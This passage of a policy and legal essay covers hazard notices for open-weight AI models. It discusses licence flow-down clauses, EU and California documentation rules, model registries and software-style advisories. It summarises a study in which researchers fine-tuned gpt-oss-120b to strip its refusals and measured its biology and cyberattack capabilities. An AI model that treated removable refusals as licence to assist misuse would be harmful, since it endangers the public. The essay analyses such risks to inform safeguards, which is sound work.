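Even a careful reader of the warning will be misled if the developer tested the wrong thing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, so these figures apply only to the model as released.

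In one test made up of long questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss-120b scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above an approximate expert baseline of 20%. The weights already contained the knowledge, or were close enough to it that a modest amount of training was sufficient.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this study before the company released gpt-oss-120b, to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI has not released either version.

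Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of other models and, where they had the scores, human experts. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. They also ran the biology tests on three open-weight models that were already public (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), because a new release adds little danger if people can already download something equally capable.

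In biology, the modified gpt-oss-120b scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. It remained below the expert baseline at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though an existing one came close on most tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On these, the modified model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

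Cybersecurity training made much less difference. On professional-level security puzzles, the modified version's score was within the margin of error of the original's and below o3's. The researchers also had the models attack five simulated networks, and every model failed on all five unless it received hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, which had little to do with security knowledge.

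Ordinary progress can remove these weaknesses. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete an attack on a different simulated network, with no hostile training reported. The findings about gpt-oss-120b still apply to that model, but a deployer shouldn't use them to judge newer models, and better tools might improve on the 2025 results.

Wallace and colleagues also describe limits to the study's comparisons. They didn't modify the competing open-weight models, so those models' worst-case scores are probably higher than reported, and gpt-oss-120b may have added even less danger than it seems. But a real attacker with more data or better tools might have got more out of gpt-oss-120b. A series of models could also reach a dangerous level even if each one looks like a small step from the last, so developers need to consider the absolute risk as well as the increase over the previous release.

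### A hazard notice for gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI spread these findings over a model card of more than thirty pages and a separate research paper. They would support a notice short enough to put at the top of the download page:

A hazard notice accompanying the weights of gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August 2025, could warn later holders that the model refuses many harmful requests, but that anyone with the weights can remove this behaviour with little loss of ability. It would advise them not to rely on refusals as their only protection, and to test the refusals themselves if their copy came from anyone other than OpenAI. It would also report what the model could do after hostile training. In biology, the model beat an approximate expert baseline on written questions about biological threats but remained below experts at correcting laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, it solved some professional-level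 security puzzles but completed none of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that it did not reach the "High" level in either area. The notice would add that OpenAI ran these tests in 2025 on a near-final version with simple tools, that better tools or extensive retraining could produce stronger results, and that the tests do not cover gpt-oss-20b or derivatives. It would advise deployers to restrict the files, programs and networks the model can reach, and to add their own checks on inputs and outputs. Anyone who modifies the model would be asked to keep the notice, add their changes to it, retest the safeguards after any training, and assume the reported capabilities remain until they have tested them.

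Most deployers would benefit most from the paragraph on safeguards, which applies to nearly every open-weight model. The biology and cybersecurity paragraphs are largely reassuring in this case, but they would matter much more for a model that had passed the tests. The same format would work for such a model.

### Selective reporting

Every result in that notice comes from the company that wanted to release the model, and developers have an incentive to choose flattering tests and leave out embarrassing ones. Chae and colleagues accept this criticism but argue that selective disclosure becomes harder to sustain if a model's card, use policy and licence all have to agree. They also recommend outside audits, checks by hosting platforms and independent testing by the community.

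The first reply is weak because the same developer writes all three documents. A developer that wants to hide a capability can leave it out of all three, and they will still agree. Outside checks are a better answer, and the gpt-oss study is a good example of what they can achieve.

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method before the release. One of them, the evaluation organisation METR (2025), made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It concluded that OpenAI had fully implemented five of the six and partly addressed the other. At METR's urging, OpenAI trained the hostile version on more material about finding errors in laboratory procedures and ran further checks on its test of that skill, an earlier version of which had overstated the models' performance. The judgement that a model was below "High" seemed to depend heavily on this test, because the older model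 o3 had already beaten expert baselines on OpenAI's other three biology tests.

METR couldn't get OpenAI to publish the criteria for "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. A deployer can therefore read that gpt-oss-120b fell below the thresholds but can't find out what they are.

The terms of the review were also restrictive. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, but it didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. It also didn't ask METR to consider one of the cases in which later holders would most need a warning, where a biology start-up, for example, retrains the model extensively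 and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

Outside review improved the gpt-oss evidence and gave readers more reason to trust it than an unreviewed model card. But outside review can't replace tests by organizations that don't need the developer's permission to publish, such as the British and American institutes that assessed Kimi K3.

### What the law requires developers to document

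The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed documentation duties. They apply to developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. *Article 53*, the European Commission's consolidated text of the relevant article, requires a developer to prepare two sets of documents. The first, under Article 53(1)(a), is technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, which the developer gives to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. The second, under Article 53(1)(b), is information for downstream providers, the firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. This must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

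A developer could read that phrase as covering dangerous capabilities, but the minimum contents listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII* include no item for dangerous capabilities or safety test results. The listed items are mostly practical: the tasks the model is for, the use policy, the licence, the size, the formats it accepts, the software it needs and the origin of its training data. The evaluation results that a hospital's software supplier would want go to the regulator.

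The same gap appears in the *Model Documentation Form*, a template that developers can use to comply. Each field shows whether its information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, and no field for downstream providers covers hazards. These providers do learn which earlier models a derivative came from, which is useful for tracing a warning. They don't receive the evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash (a short code computed from the file, used to check whether a copy is exact).

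The European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a model documentation form. A developer that signs the code must provide the documentation to downstream providers and answer their requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. A downstream provider could ask about dangerous capabilities this way, if it knew enough to ask. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the documentation but doesn't require it. Developers of open-weight models often don't know who their downstream providers are, so publication would usually be the only way to reach them all.

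Many open-weight models are exempt from both sets of documents. The exemption covers models that have a free and open-source licence and public weights, architecture and usage information. It doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations has systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission can also designate models below that figure as having it.

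gpt-oss-120b probably qualifies for the exemption. OpenAI reports that training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the top speed of such a chip in a common number format, that comes to roughly 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the limit. If so, Article 53 didn't require OpenAI to prepare documents for downstream providers at all.

Exempt developers still have to publish "information on model usage", which the European Commission (2025) interprets in its guidelines on the Act as including at least the model's capabilities and limitations. Under the guidelines, a developer loses the exemption if its licence requires separate commercial agreements for particular uses, as Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 seems to do. The guidelines aren't legally binding. They also describe the usage information as a way to help people use the model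 in practice, so a developer could probably satisfy them with a list of what the model does well.

The 2026 amendments to the Act left these duties in place. The consolidated text shows no amendment to Article 53. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Its main changes include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, now in 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Article 53 rules, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

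California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Chae and colleagues say its main duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Chae and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't reach most open-weight models, because the few models known or expected to exceed the compute threshold are closed.

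| Document | Who must get it | What it contains about hazards |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Evaluation results |
| EU documentation for downstream providers | Firms that build AI systems on the model | Capabilities and limitations in general |
| EU usage information for exempt open-source models | Nobody in particular: the developer publishes it | Capabilities and limitations in general |
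| California risk protocol | Nobody in particular: the developer publishes it | How the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk |

Only the EU documentation for downstream providers has to reach people who use the model, and even that does not have to reach individuals who download the weights for themselves. Article 53 does not require someone who passes on a copy of the weights to include the documentation.

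## The case for licence terms that bind later holders

Where the law doesn't require people to pass on a model's documentation, a developer can try to require it through the licence, the text in which the owner of a work gives others permission to use, change and share it. A hospital can ignore a model card and still run the model, but it can't run the model lawfully without the permission given in the licence. Supporters of this approach therefore want the licence to include the warning and require holders to pass it on. The developer doesn't have to wait for a new law or know who the later holders will be.

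### How a flow-down clause works

A flow-down clause requires each recipient to impose the same terms on the next. The best-known examples for AI models are in the OpenRAIL family of licences, which let anyone use and modify a model but forbid certain uses. BigScience (2022), a collaborative research project on language models, wrote one of them, OpenRAIL-M, for any developer to adopt. Under its terms a holder may distribute the model or a derivative, "provided that" the holder meets these conditions:

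- Put the licence's use restrictions into any agreement covering the model, "as an enforceable provision", and tell recipients about them.
- Give each recipient a copy of the licence.
- Mark any files that the holder changed.
- Keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices.

The broad definition of a derivative includes fine-tuned models and even a new model trained on the first one's outputs to perform similarly. Distribution includes offering the model as an online service. If developer A had used this licence, it would have covered both software firm B's medical version and hobbyist C's compressed one. B would have had to keep the use restrictions but could have chosen its other terms.

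OpenRAIL-M also requires holders to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". This is the closest term in any of these licences to a recall, because holders would have to look for a corrected version and switch to it. A later variant, OpenRAIL++-M, omits this duty.

The terms that pass to later holders list forbidden uses and contain almost no information about the model. OpenRAIL-M lists thirteen of these uses, including harassment, impersonation without consent, and "medical advice and medical results interpretation". Hospital D, which summarises patient letters, might reasonably worry about the medical ban, since many letters contain test results. It would find nothing in the terms about network attacks except a general ban on breaking the law.

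BigScience expected developers to describe the model outside the licence. In its earlier licence for the language model BLOOM, it said that the model cards would tell users about the model's limitations, and that some of the restrictions were based on those limitations. But OpenRAIL-M doesn't require anyone to pass the model card on.

BigCode, a related project on models that write code, added that duty to its own version of the licence. Anyone who shares the model must "retain all Explanatory Documentation", which includes the model card. Anyone who shares a modified model must also provide documentation "of the same or better quality" that covers the changes. C would have broken this term by uploading a file with no card. No other existing clause comes closer to requiring each holder to pass hazard notices to the next, but it preserves only what the developer chose to write, so later holders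 could comply by passing on a card that never mentioned network attacks.

### What the large developers require

Developers' own licences vary widely, and one developer may use different terms for successive models. The table compares the OpenRAIL licences with Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (last modified April 2026) and Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Kimi K2. It also includes Gemma 4, which Google released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

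| Model or licence | What a redistributor must include | Does the licence limit uses? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M (BigScience) | The licence, the use restrictions and a notice of changes | Yes |
| OpenRAIL-M (BigCode) | The licence, equivalent use restrictions, the model card and an account of changes | Yes |
| Llama 4 | The licence and a "Built with Llama" label | Yes |
| Gemma models before Gemma 4 | The terms, the use restrictions, a notice of changes and a text file with a link to the terms | Yes |
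| Gemma 4 | The licence, a notice of changes and attribution notices | No |
| Kimi K2 | The copyright and permission notices | No |

DeepSeek has its own licence agreement with an attached list of restricted uses, according to Chae and colleagues. The agreement doesn't cover the company's distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's outputs. Those come under the MIT licence and the licence of whichever base model DeepSeek started from.

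Kimi K2's licence is the MIT licence, another standard open-source text, with one added requirement. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot wrote different terms for Kimi K3 in July 2026, but those that TechInformed described also concern branding and revenue.

Google has moved away from licence terms that bind later holders. Its older Gemma terms require every redistributor to impose Google's use restrictions on the next holder. A holder whose agreement Google terminates for a breach must delete every copy. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announcement instead recommends Apache 2.0 for its "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Developers had long criticised the earlier terms as "permissive but controlled", according to *Google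 Launches Truly Open Source Gemma 4*. A developer that wants people to adopt its model has a commercial reason to drop such terms, whatever their value for safety.

### Whom a contract binds

A licence can bind people through contract and through copyright. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a court would first ask whether a later holder had agreed.

Two American decisions show that a developer achieves little by just posting terms on a web page. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded free software by clicking a button, but would have had to scroll down the page to find the licence terms. The appeals court held that they hadn't agreed to those terms. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a bookseller linked to its terms at the bottom of every page of its website, near the buttons customers used to complete a purchase. A different appeals court held that a link in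 that position didn't give customers constructive notice if the site never asked them to do anything to show agreement.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) sort online terms by how they are presented to the user. Courts generally enforce "clickwrap", where the user must click to accept. They generally don't enforce "browsewrap", where the terms are somewhere on the site and the owner treats use of the site as acceptance. Some sites fall in between, with a notice beside the sign-in button that the user accepts the terms by continuing.

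A person who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the licence, so Meta has a good claim that they agreed to it. But people regularly re-upload such models elsewhere with the licence altered or missing. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that derived models tend to have more permissive licences than the models they came from, sometimes in conflict with the original terms.

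Meta and Google have tried to avoid this problem in the wording of their licences. Under Meta's licence, a person accepts the terms by "using or distributing" the model, even without clicking to agree. Google's older terms cover Gemma "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". But a court that followed *Nguyen* would still ask whether the person had notice of the terms. A developer could give notice by writing to the holder, and continued use after the letter might count as acceptance. But a developer that can write to the holder could simply describe the hazard in the same letter.

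US courts sometimes refuse to enforce an otherwise valid contract because it gives one party the equivalent of a copyright in something copyright doesn't protect. Lawyers call this pre-emption by federal copyright law, and courts in different parts of the country disagree about how far it goes. Henderson and Lemley think terms against harmful uses are less likely to be pre-empted than terms against competition, because a ban on impersonation, for example, protects something other than control over copying. A duty to pass on warnings, which they don't discuss, is a harder case. It applies when somebody copies or distributes the model, as copyright does, but its purpose is safety, so a court could decide either way.

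### Whether copyright can reach strangers

A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a protected work without permission, including people who never agreed to anything and have never heard of the owner. In the United States, ignorance is no defence. If A has a copyright in the weights, A can permit copying on condition that people pass the warning on. Anyone who copies the model without meeting that condition has no permission, and so infringes.

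This works only if the licence makes the duty a condition of the permission. Lawyers call a mere promise by the holder a covenant, and breaking one usually leads only to a claim under the contract. The leading case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), about free software for model railways. A company had used some of the project's files in a commercial product without the credits and descriptions of changes the licence required. The trial court treated those terms as covenants. The appeals court held that they were conditions, partly because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user complied. The project's manager could therefore sue for copyright infringement.

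OpenRAIL-M uses the same two words before its list of things to pass on. BigCode's licence is less helpful because a person who shares the model only "agree[s] to" keep the model card, whereas compliance with the use restrictions is "a condition to the grants". A court might treat the use restrictions as a condition and the duty to keep the card as a covenant. C would then face a weaker claim for dropping the card than for using the model to harass somebody.

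The larger problem is that copyright may not cover the weights at all. Henderson and Lemley think weights are probably unprotected in most cases, for two main reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the training data and the method, an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. The US Copyright Office has refused to register images that a machine produced from a person's written instructions, and Henderson and Lemley think human control over training is at least as remote. Second, copyright doesn't protect a procedure or a method of operation, and a model's weights are in effect the procedure by which it turns an input into an output.

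Developers have several possible replies:

- Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, although people can't read it. But a compiler translates object code from text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.
- The developer could claim copyright in its selection of training data. Gathering whatever is available on the internet is unlikely to be creative enough, and a copyright in a collection wouldn't necessarily extend to a model trained on it.
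- The developer could train the model to memorise a text the developer owns, then argue that everyone who copies the weights copies the text. A company that made this argument would be helping the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies, since they too argue that models contain copies of their work.
- The software that runs the model probably does have copyright. But other software can run the same weights, so a holder who wants to avoid the licence can switch.

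Chae and colleagues (2026) found no settled precedent on copyright in model weights and thought protection unlikely. Henderson and Lemley report that scholars have raised similar doubts about Canadian and EU law. A developer that relies on *Jacobsen* may therefore have no copyright in its weights to enforce.

### Is hospital D bound?

Suppose A released its model under a flow-down licence and required users to click to accept it before downloading. B accepted, fine-tuned the model and published the result with the licence attached, but didn't require users to click to accept it. C then uploaded a compressed version with no licence, and D downloaded that.

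| | Does contract bind them to A's terms? | Does copyright, if the weights have it? |
|---|---|---|
| B | Yes, because B clicked to accept | Yes |
| C | Doubtful, unless C saw the terms on B's page and went ahead | Yes |
| D | No, because D saw no terms and agreed to none | Yes, although D has never seen the licence |

If the weights have no copyright, D can do whatever the general law allows. Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't," so A might have a claim against C, if C agreed to anything, but it has none against D.

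If copyright does cover the weights, D may have a licence from A on terms it has never read, because under OpenRAIL-M each contributor grants permission directly to whoever uses the model. If D has no such licence, it infringes copyright by copying the file. A could sue D in either case, but D still wouldn't know that the model can attack a network. A flow-down clause can protect D only by making B and C pass the warning on, and binding D does little to achieve that.

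It is also unclear who could sue C. In *Open RAIL M Unclear*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) imagined someone using an improved version of a BigScience model to harass him. He asked whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, and whether the company that had improved the model had to sue. He concluded that he didn't know. D would face the same uncertainty if it was harmed because C had dropped the warning.

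Developers have shown little interest in going to court. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, though some had suspended accounts. Developers had good opportunities to sue, because almost all licences for open-weight image generators forbid making sexual images of people without their consent, and many users make them anyway. San Francisco's city attorney sued website owners over such images, but the developers didn't. A developer that sued might encourage courts to strike down terms like its own. Many AI companies have another reason to hesitate, since they trained their models on material from websites whose terms may have forbidden it.

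### The conflict with open-source licences

Most developers of popular models don't use restrictive licences. Of the 500 models Chae and colleagues surveyed, 223 were under Apache 2.0 and 63 were under the MIT licence. The MIT licence lets people deal in the software "without restriction". Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, change and distribute the work, and lists all the conditions for passing it on. Chae and colleagues conclude that this leaves no room for a separate acceptable use policy. Alibaba, for instance, has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but it releases most of them under Apache 2.0 and the model cards don't mention the policy. A user accused of breaking the policy could point to the licence in response.

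The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source, deliberately withholds approval from licences that restrict fields of endeavour, so an open-source licence can't exclude weapons research or any other activity. Supporters of open source value this because a company that combines software from many sources doesn't have to check its business against a different list of forbidden uses for each one. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, cited a finding that 96% of code bases contain open-source software (CDT 2024). Use restrictions can also be vague, and they leave private companies to decide what is acceptable. Henderson and Lemley add that such restrictions discourage honest research, and would rather have legislatures than developers decide which uses of AI to forbid.

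Chae and colleagues accept the conflict and propose a revised Apache 2.0 for open-weight models. Their main changes are:

- The licence covers a "Model" and its "Output" instead of source and object code.
- The permission comes from the "rightsholder" instead of the "copyright owner", and covers intellectual property "or other rights".
- Anyone who distributes a derivative must state in a model card that they changed the model.
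- Anyone who uses the model to build another must put the original model's name at the start of the new one's.
- Users must follow an acceptable use policy, for which Chae and colleagues borrow Meta's policy for Llama 4. The developer can terminate the licence for a serious breach.

The naming rule would have been particularly useful to D. C gave its file a new name, but this licence would have required that name to begin with A's name for the model, so D could have searched for warnings about the original. The change to "rightsholder" matters less, because new wording can't create a right in the weights that the law doesn't recognise.

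Chae and colleagues also replace Apache's NOTICE file with the model card. Apache 2.0 already requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the attribution notices in that file, if there is one. The revised clause still seems to cover only the "attribution notices" in the card, and it excludes notices that don't "pertain to" the derivative. B could keep the credits, delete the paragraph on network attacks, and argue that it had complied.

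The open-source objection is much weaker against a duty to pass on warnings than against a ban on certain uses. The licence would allow any use, including weapons research, as long as a text file of warnings stayed with the model. Open-source licences already require people to preserve notices and mark their changes, so this duty would be similar. It could still conflict with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require derivatives to carry the same licence with no extra restrictions. Someone who merged a copyleft model with one that carried a hazard clause might be unable to satisfy both licences.

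### A clause for the warning itself

A developer could add such a clause to a permissive licence without limiting how anyone uses the model. It might read:

> You may distribute the Model or a Derivative, under any name and in any format, provided that you: (a) include the original developer's latest published hazard notice, and display its summary wherever others can download the weights; (b) name the model you started from and describe what you changed; (c) add any dangerous capability or safeguard failure you have found, without instructions for exploiting it; (d) leave each warning in place even if your tests contradict it, and publish those tests beside it; and (e) distribute on terms that include this section. If you do not meet these conditions, your permission to distribute ends. You regain it if you meet them within 30 days of learning of the breach. Anyone who received the Model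 from you may keep using it and may enforce this section against you.

The words "provided that" are there because of *Jacobsen*. The reference to the latest notice is for cases like GLM-5.3, where researchers found something important two months after the release. Anyone who uploaded a derivative after that would have to include the new finding, but people who had uploaded one earlier would not. Under (d), B would have to keep a warning even if it believed that medical training had removed the danger. Readers would see the warning and B's evidence together.

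The last sentence protects D from losing its model because of C's mistake and gives an answer to Mitchell's question about who can sue. A court might not accept that answer. D could enforce the clause only as part of a contract that C had agreed to.

The remedies for a breach depend on the same unsettled legal questions. If A had a valid copyright, it could ask a court to order C to stop distributing the file until C restored the notice. A could also send a copyright complaint to the host, which would be much cheaper than a lawsuit, but it would have to state in good faith that it owned a copyright. Under contract law alone, A's usual remedy would be money for its losses. A gives the model away, so it loses almost nothing when C drops a warning, while D and its patients bear the risk. A court might instead order C to restore the notice, but A would first have to find a renamed file among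 millions.

For these reasons, Chae and colleagues don't want to depend on lawsuits. They suggest that hosts make people acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, and that they remove models that people repeatedly misuse. A clear clause would help with both. A host that finds a derivative without its notice could point to a specific breach and ask the uploader to correct it, without judging whether the model is dangerous. Many uploaders would probably comply, since it would take only a few minutes. The clause would be much less effective against an uploader who removed the warning on purpose.

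A legislature could also make such clauses compulsory. California's AI Transparency Act does something similar for hidden labels that identify AI-generated content. As Henderson and Lemley describe the Act, a developer that licenses a generative AI system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the system able to add those labels. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled them, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A similar law on hazard notices would give developers a reason to enforce the clause. But Henderson and Lemley warn legislators against relying on licence terms that no court has tested. A law that worked only through licences would also not cover a hospital that had never received a licence.

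## The case for a public register and hazard advisories

If somebody kept a public register of known hazards, a hospital that received a model file with no model card or licence could still look the model up. The register's keeper could also update it, whereas a downloaded model card or licence stays as it was on the day of the download. People who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August 2026 have nothing in those documents about the attacks Epoch AI reported in October. A register could have included that finding the day it was reported. A legislature could also give every deployer constructive notice, which means the law would treat them as knowing what the register contains.

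Supporters have proposed two kinds of record. In a registry, developers report their models to a government, usually before release. In an advisory system, whoever finds a hazard publishes a notice about it, as software security researchers have done for decades.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight model that makes images from written descriptions. The company Runway published the weights on Hugging Face in October 2022. People discovered only after the release that the model could produce child sexual abuse material, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding hundreds of known abuse images in a public dataset that the developers had drawn on to train the model. Runway removed the weights from Hugging Face in August 2024.

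Transformer reports that the model still circulates widely. Everyone who had downloaded it kept a working copy, and another account reposted the files on Hugging Face as a mirror of Runway's deleted page. But Casper and colleagues point out that withdrawing a model can make it much harder to get.

By deleting its page, Runway also removed the most obvious place for a warning. A register entry would have outlasted the page and could have recorded what researchers found and when Runway withdrew the model. It wouldn't have deterred anyone who wanted the model to make abuse images, but a company that had innocently built a drawing tool on Stable Diffusion 1.5 could have learned from it that it needed to switch.

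### Registration before release

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They proposed requiring developers of the largest models to register them and to tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would ask developers for proof of registration. Hadfield and her colleagues expected most people who complied to be harmless, and thought that refusing to register would identify those who deserved closer scrutiny.

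McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, developed this into a detailed design, with Hadfield as a co-author. A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.
- The training data came to at least 10<sup>14</sup> tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
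- The model uses at least 10<sup>12</sup> of its weights at a time while running.
- Training took at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the model either learned mainly from data in a high-risk field or has shown that it makes dangerous work in such a field easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cybersecurity, and the ability of a model to copy or improve itself.

McKernon and colleagues chose these example figures to exclude every model released before 2024. Many open-weight models would escape the first three conditions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for instance, falls well short of the figures for computing and size. The fourth condition could cover smaller models, but for a general-purpose model it depends on somebody having demonstrated the danger. UK AISI and CAISI published their evidence about Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released the model, by which time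 registration would already have been due. A developer could also avoid the fourth condition by not testing. Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the document accompanying DeepSeek's v3.2 model.

A registry entry would include the developer's contact details, whether the weights are open, the model's size and training, its functions, and how the developer protects it from theft. The developer would also have to submit the results of any safety tests it had run. McKernon and colleagues didn't want to require particular tests, because they thought the science of testing was too immature. A government could still use entries with no test results to identify which models to test itself.

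Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. If Z.ai had registered GLM-5.3 in August, it might not have had to revisit the entry until February, more than three months after Epoch AI's finding.

Developers could also group similar models into a family and give full details only for the most capable ones. A new version would need a complete entry if it exceeded those models by some margin, such as 20%, in size, computing, training data or a dangerous capability. This would work well for a company's own updates but poorly for a derivative like software firm B's medical version of developer A's model. Fine-tuning adds little computing and usually no size, so B could badly damage the safeguards without passing any of these margins.

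The larger problem is that later holders couldn't read the entries. McKernon and colleagues recommended that only approved officials see them, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because test results could help people misuse a model. The public could check only whether a developer had registered a given model. Hospital D could therefore learn that A's model was in the registry, but not that the model could attack a network.

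D might end up worse informed. Under the proposal, registered developers would receive a digital certificate and a logo to display to customers. The registry would set no safety standards, so the logo would show only that the developer had filled in the form. A hospital could easily mistake it for a sign that the model was safe.

### What governments register now

McKernon and colleagues also described the registers and reporting rules that existed in 2024:

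| | What it covers | What the entry or report contains |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI systems in high-risk uses, such as education and law enforcement | Basic contact information |
| China | Algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion | The provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment |
| New York City | Tools that help city agencies make decisions | The agency, the tool's purpose and function, and its training data |
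| US executive order of 2023 | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Safety test results and how the developer protects the weights |

Only the American order required evidence of dangerous capabilities, and that information went to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. None of the four lists an item for derivatives.

The European database lists AI systems by their use. It would include a system that marks school exams, for example, but not an open-weight model itself. The AI Act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but that list doesn't have to describe what the models can do.

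A Chinese developer could in principle report a cyber capability in its self-assessment, but China designed its registry mainly to manage AI's effect on public opinion. China's AI rules still focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to the Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

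In 2026, the White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain advanced models. According to The Next Web, it didn't cover open-weight models, whose later holders are the hardest to reach.

### How software advisories work

In December 2021, security researchers revealed that attackers could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The fault was in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. Companies that had never heard of Log4j had it somewhere in their systems, much as hospital D had A's model without knowing it. The advisory about the fault had five parts that would also be useful in a notice about a model:

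| | Log4j | Kimi K3's ability to attack a network |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2021-44228 | A similar number, which would refer to the capability and not to one file |
| Affected versions | 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1 | The weights Moonshot published, and every derivative until somebody has retested it |
| Severity | 10 out of 10 | Finished a simulated attack in one of ten attempts, given initial access to the network and up to 100 million tokens |
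| Remedy | Install version 2.15.0 | Nothing removes the capability, so limit the networks and programs the model can reach |
| Subscription | Scanning software finds the component by name and version | The deployer must know which model it has |

The identifier comes from a shared international catalogue, so everyone who discusses a fault knows they mean the same one. Many companies run scanners that check their installed software against the published advisories. The public record was also easy to correct. The first Log4j fix was incomplete, and within days the project released further versions and changed its advice.

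The remedy is the hardest part to adapt. Software users can usually remove a fault by installing a newer version, but newer AI models tend to be more capable. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. But it still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so a deployer who upgraded would have a model that was better at hacking.

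For some hazards, the people best placed to act don't have the model. GLM-5.3 can turn browser security fixes into attacks. No one can remove that ability from the copies in circulation, but browser makers can get the fixes to users faster. An advisory about a dangerous capability should therefore go to the likely targets as well as to deployers.

This also affects when to publish. Researchers who find a software fault usually tell the developer first and give it time to prepare a fix, a practice called coordinated disclosure. When no fix can remove a capability, delaying publication helps only if someone else can prepare in the meantime. It would make sense to tell the browser makers first, wait a short fixed period, and then publish whether or not the model's developer had replied.

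Severity is also hard to rate. A software fault gets a single score, but what a model can do depends on the tools and access the deployer gives it, and better tools may appear after the test. A notice that describes the test is therefore more useful than a score out of ten, and it needs to include the date of the test.

Software security also has a method that would suit derivatives. A company whose product uses a component with a known fault can publish a short statement, called a VEX, that the product is affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. B could do the same for its medical model. D would learn even from an "under investigation" status that the warning about A's model might apply to its own.

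### Who receives reports of AI flaws

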